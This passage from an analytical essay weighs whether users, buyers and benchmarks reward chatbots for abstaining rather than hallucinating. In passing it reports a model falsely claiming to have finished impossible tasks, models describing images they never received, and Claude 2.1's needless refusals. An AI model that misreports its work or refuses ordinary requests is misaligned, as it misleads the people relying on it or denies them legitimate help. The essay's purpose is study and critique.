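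In a second experiment with 377 people, some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, some never found out, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket. The table shows how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it completely).

| Information about accuracy | Confident advisers | Unconfident advisers |
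|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When participants had free information, they responded to advisers' accuracy, and the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be due to chance. When they had no information, they followed confident advisers almost completely, whether or not the advice was good. They did so despite some doubts, rating the credibility of confident, accurate advisers at 3.54, compared with 4.41 when they could see that the advice was right.

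When the information was for sale, only 44% of participants ever bought it. The price was high, since a participant could earn at most two tickets per photograph, but it was the same for everyone. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Sanders advises chatbot users to "trust, but verify", but in this experiment a confident tone made people less likely to verify.

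Participants who bought no information moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.42 towards an unconfident one. The adviser's confidence made no difference among those who bought information. Participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the rest of the results.

Price and Stone's students also saw how the advisers performed, and Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why this feedback didn't protect them. The students didn't have to make their own predictions, so they may have paid less attention. Overconfidence of 15 percentage points may also have been too small to notice, whereas it is easy to notice when advisers are 95% sure and wrong five times in a row. This last explanation suggests that users may not punish overconfidence in chatbots, because a chatbot that is right most of the time and slightly overconfident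 resembles Price and Stone's adviser more than Sah's.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Advisers often believe that clients want certainty. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes how one of its writers was told to give more precise financial advice to seem more confident and win clients. An economist who makes population projections for local councils recalls that planners usually want a single number (*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice, but they do dislike advisors who are uncertain*, Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2022).

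*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, in which people disliked advisers who sounded unsure of themselves but did not dislike advice that described the outcome as uncertain.

In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and could earn more by being right. Each piece of advice supposedly came from a different person, and all of it was good, because the researchers took it from betting markets. They varied how confident the adviser sounded separately from how certain the advice was. The blog quotes the paper's results for each wording:

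| Wording | Effect on ratings of the advice |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but …" before the advice | Worse than a confident opening |
| "I am very confident that …" before the advice | Better than without it |
| A range of outcomes | No worse than a single outcome |
| "There is a 57% chance that" the team will win | Better than saying that it will win |
| "There is about a 57% chance" | Better than saying that it will win |
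| "I am X% confident that …" | The same as saying that it will win |
| The team "will probably win" | Worse than saying that it will win |

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. When they had to choose, more than 80% picked an adviser who gave an approximate probability over one who said what would happen.

The distinction between the adviser and the advice doesn't explain every row of the table. "Probably" describes the game, not the adviser, yet participants gave lower ratings to advice that used it. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* also notes this exception. People may prefer a percentage because it suggests that someone has done a calculation, but participants also didn't object to hearing that one outcome was "more likely" than another.

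A later set of experiments measured how much people relied on such advice rather than how they rated it. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied …* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), 17,615 participants across 12 studies made a numerical prediction, saw an adviser's best guess and then decided how much to rely on it. Some saw only the guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

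In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with the range, though in some of those 11 the difference was too small to rule out chance. This was true whether or not people knew how the adviser had performed before. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that someone who admits the future is uncertain may be more believable, and that a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable.

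These results suggest that whether users leave a chatbot that expresses doubt could depend on its wording. Participants disliked statements similar to "I think it's 30 September, but I'm not certain" and preferred ones similar to "There is about an 80% chance that it's 30 September." If people react to chatbots in the same way, a chatbot could express uncertainty without losing its developer customers, contrary to what Sanders suggests.

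That reassurance is weakest where hallucination is most likely. In one of the 2018 studies, uncertain advice was more popular when it gave a higher probability. A model without information about someone's birthday could give only a tiny probability for any date, which would be almost useless to the reader.

### Differences between a human adviser and a chatbot

Xing thinks users would leave an adviser who says "I don't know" to three questions in ten, but none of these experiments tested that behaviour. The advisers sounded unsure, gave ranges or claimed only 30% confidence, but they always offered something to act on. People who accept "about a 57% chance" might still leave an adviser who often gives no answer. Research on human advisers therefore gives the least support to the premise that Xing's argument depends on most, that users would leave.

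The questions also differ in kind. Gaertig and Simmons mostly asked about games that hadn't been played, where even the best expert can only give odds, whereas a birthday is a fact that somebody already knows. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) asked whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive could explain why some research favours confident experts and other research favours experts who give ranges. If so, people might forgive an adviser for not knowing the future but not for failing to know a fact. Xing's prediction would then be more likely to hold for a chatbot that people use to look things up than the sports experiments imply. In the weight-guessing experiments, which are closer to factual questions, confident advisers did have more influence when nobody could check them.

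Chatbots also give reasons, whereas the advice in most of these experiments was a bare number or a short prediction, which left people little to judge except its confidence. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, expect the confidence heuristic to matter most for questions on which arguments are hard to formulate. When a question has a demonstrably right answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others by argument without sounding very sure. A chatbot can show the steps of a calculation, so a modest tone might not make its answer much less persuasive. It has far less to show in support of an answer about someone's birthday. It can also give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

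Some differences between these studies and chatbot use matter less than one might expect. In 10 of the 12 studies from 2023, the advice came from a statistical model, and participants still tended to follow it more when it came with a range. Sah and colleagues' advisers communicated only in writing, as most chatbots do, so they couldn't convey confidence through face or voice. But a statistical model that predicts football scores doesn't hold a conversation, so experiments with AI-generated answers are a better guide to how people respond when a chatbot expresses doubt.

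Always sounding sure could hurt a chatbot that people use for a long time. Sah and colleagues' participants got advice on five or ten photographs in one sitting, but someone may ask a chatbot thousands of questions on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied, and could even gain from lowering their average confidence if they varied it more. A chatbot that was firm about capital cities and hesitant about obscure birthdays might benefit in the same way, as long as users saw enough of its firm answers to notice the difference.

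## The argument that buyers pay for reliability

Xing predicts that consumers would abandon a cautious ChatGPT, but makes an exception for AI that runs critical business operations. Xing argues that when AI agents handle supply chains, financial trading or medical diagnosis, a hallucination costs far more than the computation needed to tell whether the model is unsure, so the computation is worth paying for. But Xing thinks consumer products still set developers' priorities.

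On the third view, the exception covers much of the market. A false statement in a court filing, a fare policy or a consultant's report costs somebody money. If the people who lose money can sue the model's developer, negotiate a lower price or switch to a model that makes fewer errors, the developer loses money too, and has a reason to train its model to say "I don't know". Plenty of evidence shows that buyers lose money, but cases in which the developer did too are much harder to find.

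### Fines for lawyers and a refund from Deloitte

Lawyers have the best-documented losses. In a personal injury case against the airline Avianca, two of them used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

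The case appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. The database mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *AI Hallucination Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reported that it grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that it had 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

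The quarterly counts are more informative than the running total, which can hardly fall. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. The latest counts may still grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinated filings a major problem. If he is right about the cause, developers have reduced the errors that get lawyers fined, but not necessarily because lawyers paid for greater reliability.

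Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American cases in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 158 of the lawyers' cases had a recorded penalty or fee award, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, for briefs with 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations.

The risk of a $3,000 fine would not by itself persuade a lawyer to pay much more for a cautious model. Suppose a lawyer files 100 briefs a year, and the cautious model cuts the chance of a fine from 2 in 1,000 briefs to 1 in 1,000. The lawyer would save an average of $300 a year (100 × 0.001 × $3,000). Losing a client or the right to practise would cost far more. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in one case $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

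The database does little to help other lawyers choose a model, because the records rarely show which one made the errors. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 cases. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, which may just reflect how many lawyers use it. Judges also expect lawyers to check every citation, whatever the tool. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers, in a case where a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers.

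Consultants can lose fees over invented material in their reports. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of the price of a government report that cost about A$440,000, because the report contained invented academic references and an invented quotation, according to Voss (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay that carries Claude's byline, puts the refund at A$97,587, or about 22% of the contract. The refund came from Deloitte, which had sold the report, not from the model's developer.

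Many losses are less visible. The same essay cites an estimate by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford that "workslop", meaning poor work produced with AI, costs $186 per employee per month. That figure covers much more than false statements. An employer that never traces the lost time to a particular model has no reason to replace that model.

### Liability for a chatbot's false statements

Companies that put a chatbot on their website have had little success blaming it for what it tells customers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the best-known case. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy and refused the claim. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British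 Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports a similar ruling from Germany against two doctors whose company offers beauty treatments. The company's chatbot had falsely called them specialists in fields such as plastic and aesthetic surgery. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and prohibited the claims, though it allowed an appeal. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision as of June, but a 2025 California law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

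*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that this principle is right because an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, as an employee does. The principle gives companies with customer-service chatbots a direct reason to prefer a model that abstains. If Air Canada's chatbot had referred Moffatt to an employee, the airline would have paid for a few minutes of staff time and avoided a legal case.

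Claims against the companies that make or operate the AI have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2025). The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT made things up and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. The court also credited OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

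The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a similar result when it dismissed a student's claim over a chatbot's false information. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the chatbot gave the student inaccurate information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The court found that the promise didn't bind the provider, that the provider had given warnings and taken precautions against hallucination, and that the student had shown no actual harm.

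German courts have been less forgiving. In May 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), the court treated the summary as Google's own statement because it contained assertions found nowhere in the pages it cited. The court also rejected the defence that users should check for themselves, because the summary read as a complete answer and carried no visible warning. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). A Hamburg court had already held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable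 for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026).

In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google's former chatbot, Bard, had defamed him with false accusations of sexual assault. The judge left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), so the decision doesn't establish that Google is liable.

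A developer may be able to avoid such claims without making its model express doubt. AEI (2025) argues that the *Walters* ruling gives developers a reason both to warn users and to reduce errors. Warnings are much cheaper than reducing errors. A standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes costs OpenAI almost nothing, but it doesn't show a reader which of two dates is a guess. A post on Eric Goldman's blog says that if such notices are enough to defeat a defamation claim, this category of lawsuit is pointless.

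That protection may not last. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will keep their weight in court as people come to trust chatbots more. The Munich ruling gives companies a stronger reason to withhold doubtful claims, and Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search tools will respond by not naming businesses they can't clearly identify. But the threat of a lawsuit encourages caution mainly about people and companies that might sue, and a user who gets the wrong date for somebody's birthday has no claim worth bringing.

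### Insurance, contracts and surveys of buyers

Insurers could reward reliability more directly than courts do. If a hospital paid a lower premium for using a model that made fewer false statements, developers would have a reason to compete for its business by reducing errors. In 2026, however, many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risks at all. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and the professional policies that cover errors in a firm's work.

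Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Most companies haven't bought AI-specific cover either, she told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach. He warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

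These exclusions could raise or lower demand for reliable models. A company without cover pays for every error itself, so a model that makes fewer errors is worth more to it. But if the exclusion applies to all AI, the company can't regain cover by choosing a better model. The exclusions also don't show what insurers think of hallucination in particular, since a broad exclusion applies equally to other harms, such as discrimination by a hiring tool.

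Developers' standard terms also leave much of the risk with the customer. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told people not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but these contracts are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell how often developers have promised a maximum error rate or a refund for false answers.

Most businesses use AI despite its errors. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, quotes a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI. Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey said their organisation had suffered negative consequences from inaccurate AI output. Buyers may still care about accuracy, because a company can use AI to draft emails without using it for contracts.

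Buyers who say in a survey that accuracy matters may still pick the cheapest model, so general concern about accuracy is weak evidence that they will pay for it. Researchers would get better evidence by asking buyers which models they had rejected because of false answers, and how many extra abstentions they would accept to avoid such answers.

### What developers advertise

Developers seem to believe that reliability helps sell models, because they advertise it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that with web search on, the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. OpenAI also reported a test in which it removed the images from prompts that asked about them. Its earlier model o3 confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This test measures abstention more directly than the error rate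 does, because the only good response is to say that the image is missing.

Google's public statements have put more of the responsibility on users. In January 2026, Dawn Bloxwich, who directs responsible development at Google DeepMind, called hallucinations an "unintended byproduct" of models' creativity, according to Voss. After the Munich ruling, Google repeated the argument the court had just rejected, that people can "dig deeper and verify" (quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026)).

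As early as November 2023, Anthropic was advertising that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 and was significantly more likely to decline to answer than to give incorrect information.

### How people reacted to more cautious models

Claude 2.1 was received less well than this argument would predict, and many users complained that it refused too often. In one widely shared example, it declined to explain how to "kill" a process, the ordinary term for stopping a running program. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily and advertised the new ones as less likely to do so.

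This gives Xing's prediction some support, but the best-known complaints were that the model treated harmless requests as dangerous, not that it admitted ignorance. Anthropic also changed other things in Claude 2.1, including its price and the length of documents it could read. The company didn't publish subscriber numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether customers left or why.

Users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, and within days OpenAI brought the older model back for paying customers. Many of the protesters missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and little suggests that they objected to GPT-5 admitting ignorance. Still, GPT-5's lower error rate didn't satisfy them, which suggests that some paying customers value other qualities more than reliability.

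Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may eventually provide a better test. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a hallucination rate of 4.2% for it on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so Carbon mostly abstained when it couldn't answer correctly. Voss writes that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which misstates the measure. Google had not yet released the model, so the public could not yet accept or reject it.

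Hetzscholdt's essay suggests why developers might hesitate to follow. An unhelpful refusal is obvious at once and draws complaints of "over-refusal", whereas an invented answer looks like a success until somebody checks it. If so, developers will hear more about needless abstentions than about false answers, even if the false answers do more harm.

### Who has a reason to pay

Consumers have the weakest reason to pay for reliability. Many use a free chatbot, and if it gets a birthday wrong, they usually suffer no more than some embarrassment.

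Professionals who sign their work have more to lose. An invented case takes a lawyer time to check and may lead to a fine if the lawyer misses it. If a model flags uncertain citations, the lawyer can start with those. But the lawyer has to check every citation anyway, and so might still prefer to buy a more confident model that is faster or writes better.

The argument is strongest for companies that run models without supervision, for example to answer customers or process invoices. Nobody reads each output before it takes effect, so the company depends on the model to stop and pass difficult cases to an employee. A false report of success is especially harmful here. In one external test, according to Hetzscholdt's essay, GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. A company that relied on such a claim might not discover the problem until its software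 failed.

If these companies pay for reliability, their spending should affect sales, but we can't tell how much from a developer's revenue. One customer may choose Claude because it writes better code, another Gemini because it comes with Google's office software, and a third DeepSeek because it is cheap. Developers also tend to improve several things at once. Suppose a new model makes half as many false statements as the old one, writes better code and costs 30% less, and its sales double. The better code and lower price could account for all of the growth. If the new model also declines to answer more often, that might even have driven some customers away.

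A developer could test this argument by randomly assigning customers to one of two versions of a model, offered at the same price and differing only in how readily they abstain from answering, and then comparing renewal rates. It would need to report results for businesses and consumers separately, because they might want opposite things. No developer appears to have published such a test.

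## Whether today's leaderboards still reward guessing

Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". Two months after their preprint appeared, Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. In January 2026, the company added it to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into a single ranking. Guessing at facts can now lower a model's place in that ranking, though most of the index still gives credit only for success.

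### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for building the benchmark. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has one short answer that only an expert is likely to know. One such answer is the energy content of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place.

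Models answer from memory, without web search. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model grades the responses. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a reliable source, the question counts as not attempted.

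That last grade applies only when the model gives no answer, so AA-Omniscience rewards abstention but not hedging. An answer such as "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not certain" should count as incorrect.

Its two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A model that abstained from every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

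The hallucination rate doesn't measure what share of a model's answers are false or how much the model knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

### Results since November 2025

In the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 got more questions right.

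Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with a net score of 13, mostly because it answered more questions correctly (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). It rarely abstained. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports its hallucination rate as 88%, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports 91% for a smaller model in the same family. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, also mainly through higher accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

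By early November 2026, Google's models had become the cautious ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest hallucination rates as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. (Voss's figure of 4.2% for Carbon matches Argon's rate, so the article may have confused the two models.)

Anthropic's models had moved the other way. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when unsure, and its rate rose to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1's rate had reached 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5.

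The table shows results per 100 questions. Some figures were calculated from others that Artificial Analysis published, so they may be off by a point. "Neither" combines abstentions and partially correct answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
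| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54 | 41 | 5 | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus but gave fewer wrong answers, 24 per 100 questions compared with 31. It knew far more, which left fewer questions to get wrong, but it guessed at most of those. (Artificial Analysis changed its grading model between the two tests, so this comparison is approximate.)

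Scores on version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. It also added questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower as a result. But the revision probably doesn't explain much of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 88% and Carbon's 11%, because Fable 5.1's rate was about the same on both versions.

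These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November.

### Two ways to score well

On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. An accuracy ranking puts Fable 5.1 first, while the net score puts Carbon first. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, the two models tie when

68 − 22L = 59 − 5L

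which gives L = 9/17, or about 0.53. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice if an error costs less than about half of what a right answer is worth, as in a pub quiz with no penalty for guessing. Carbon is better if an error costs more, as it would in a hospital.

This comparison reflects how the models responded to one instruction, which didn't specify a penalty. Fable 5.1 might abstain as often as Carbon if the prompt said that an error would lose nine points, and an open rubric would test that.

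Argon's results show the drawback of going further. Since it isn't among the top three models by net score, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Argon but a better net score, because it has more knowledge or abstains less often.

### What guessing does to the Intelligence Index

Developers may pay more attention to the Intelligence Index than to any single test within it. The index counts accuracy and "non-hallucination" (1 minus the hallucination rate) as separate components, rather than using the AA-Omniscience net score. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy 8% of the index and non-hallucination 4%. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that these weights rose to 10% and 5% in September. Version 5.0 kept them in October.

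Because accuracy counts for twice as much, a developer might still gain by making a model guess. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a calculation of when that is true, but readers can work it out from the published weights.

Let a be the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions. AA-Omniscience then contributes this many points to the index:

10a + 5(1 − h)

Suppose the model replaces a small share of its abstentions with answers that each have a probability p of being right. Accuracy rises in proportion to p. The hallucination rate changes for two reasons: the guesses that fail add wrong answers, and those that succeed leave fewer responses over which to average the existing errors. Relative to the share of questions affected, the rate rises by

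(1 − p + ph) / (1 − a)

The guesses raise the index only if 10p is greater than 5 times that amount, which simplifies to

p > 1 / (2(1 − a) + 1 − h)

Carbon, with an accuracy of about 0.59 and a hallucination rate of 0.11, should answer only when it is at least about 58% sure. This threshold is slightly stricter than the net score's 50%.

For Fable 5.1, the threshold is about 1.05. No probability can exceed 1, so answering instead of abstaining would lower its index score even if the answer were certain to be right.

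This is because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 22 wrong and abstains on 10, a rate of 68.8% (22 of 32). If it turned one abstention into a right answer, the rate would rise to 71.0% (22 of 31). The extra right answer would raise the index by 0.10 points through accuracy and lower it by 0.11 through non-hallucination.

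This loss is tiny, and rounding in the published figures could be hiding a small gain. Correcting a wrong answer would still raise the model's score, since it improves both components. But under the formula, a model that already answers many questions correctly and also makes many errors gets almost no credit for answering a question it had previously declined.

Artificial Analysis could avoid this by counting wrong answers as a share of all questions. With the same two-to-one weighting, a wrong answer would lose half as much as a right answer gained, and the threshold for guessing would be a one-third chance of being right for every model.

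Guessing can do much more damage to a cautious model. If Carbon guessed at every question it now leaves unanswered and got 20% of those guesses right, its accuracy would rise by about 7 percentage points, but its hallucination rate would reach 100% and its index score would fall by about 3.7 points.

The non-hallucination component is also large enough to affect the ranking. Carbon currently earns about two points more than Fable 5.1 from AA-Omniscience. If accuracy counted for the full 15%, Carbon would earn 1.4 points less. Only one point separated Carbon from third-placed Gemini 4 Neon in the 18 November ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

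It is less clear that developers respond to this incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the index to fewer hallucinations and better performance on agentic tasks. Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of comparable size, but at most five of those points could have come directly from the non-hallucination component.

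Anthropic's models were scored the same way, and Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5. The changes in accuracy and hallucination rate alone would have lowered its score on the index by about a quarter of a point, but the score rose by four points because the model improved on other tests. A developer can therefore reach the top of the index without reducing its model's hallucination rate.

### The other 85% of the index

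The rest of the index mostly measures success. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists these weights for version 5.0:

| Test | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Office documents that meet set criteria and compare well with other models' work |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research tasks that pass every automated check |
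| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and non-hallucination (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Computing tasks that pass every automated check |
| CritPt v2 | 10% | Right answers to physics problems |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Right answers to expert questions |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completed steps in office workflows |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion |

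HLE-Diamond is the clearest case of accuracy-only scoring. It is a 2026 revision of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey. Models are asked to state their confidence in each answer, but the score used in the index depends only on whether the answer is right.

AutomationBench-AA penalises some mistakes by giving a model zero for a task if it changes anything the task's guardrails say must not be changed. A reckless step can therefore lose a model the credit for steps it has already completed. But a model that does nothing also gets zero, so a reckless attempt never scores worse than stopping at the start.

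Artificial Analysis gave a reasonable defence of this approach when it launched AA-Omniscience. It argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work.

That defence is weaker when nobody checks the result. An automated check can detect that a program doesn't work, but a model that reports the failure gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that claims success.

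In some tests, the instructions also discourage giving up. AA-Briefcase gives the model a tool for abandoning impossible tasks, such as those missing a necessary file, but tells it not to use the tool "to escape difficulty". This stops models from avoiding hard work, but it may also encourage a model that is unsure whether a task is possible to hand in something anyway.

### Harvey LAB-AA and invented facts in legal work

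Harvey LAB-AA, another Artificial Analysis test, penalizes made-up content much more severely. It is based on a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. In each of the test's 120 private tasks, which cover 24 areas of law, a model reads case documents and writes a memo, contract revisions or similar work. Three language models then judge the result against a list of criteria, typically about 55 per task.

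Version 1.1 adds a check for hallucinations. One model lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second model reviews each one and dismisses weak objections. If any remaining hallucination is "material", meaning it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the whole task scores zero.

The reason for the change somewhat supports the view that buyers want reliability. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, legal experts in Harvey's studies said hallucinations were a primary factor when they chose between two otherwise comprehensive documents. This is evidence of what lawyers prefer when they examine the work, but not of what their firms will pay for.

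The penalty changes which models look best. The table shows selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. The final score is the average share of judges who found that a model's work met every criterion, after the penalty for hallucinations.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
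| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15, but it came tenth because it averaged more than one material hallucination per task. GPT-6 Astra met far fewer criteria but scored almost the same because it hallucinated very little.

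Even so, the final score doesn't always favour a model that admits a gap. Suppose a memo must state a contract's end date, and the model can't find it. Leaving the date out fails one criterion, so the memo scores zero. Inventing a date or abandoning the task also scores zero. The penalty mainly discourages models from adding unsupported claims to work that would otherwise pass.

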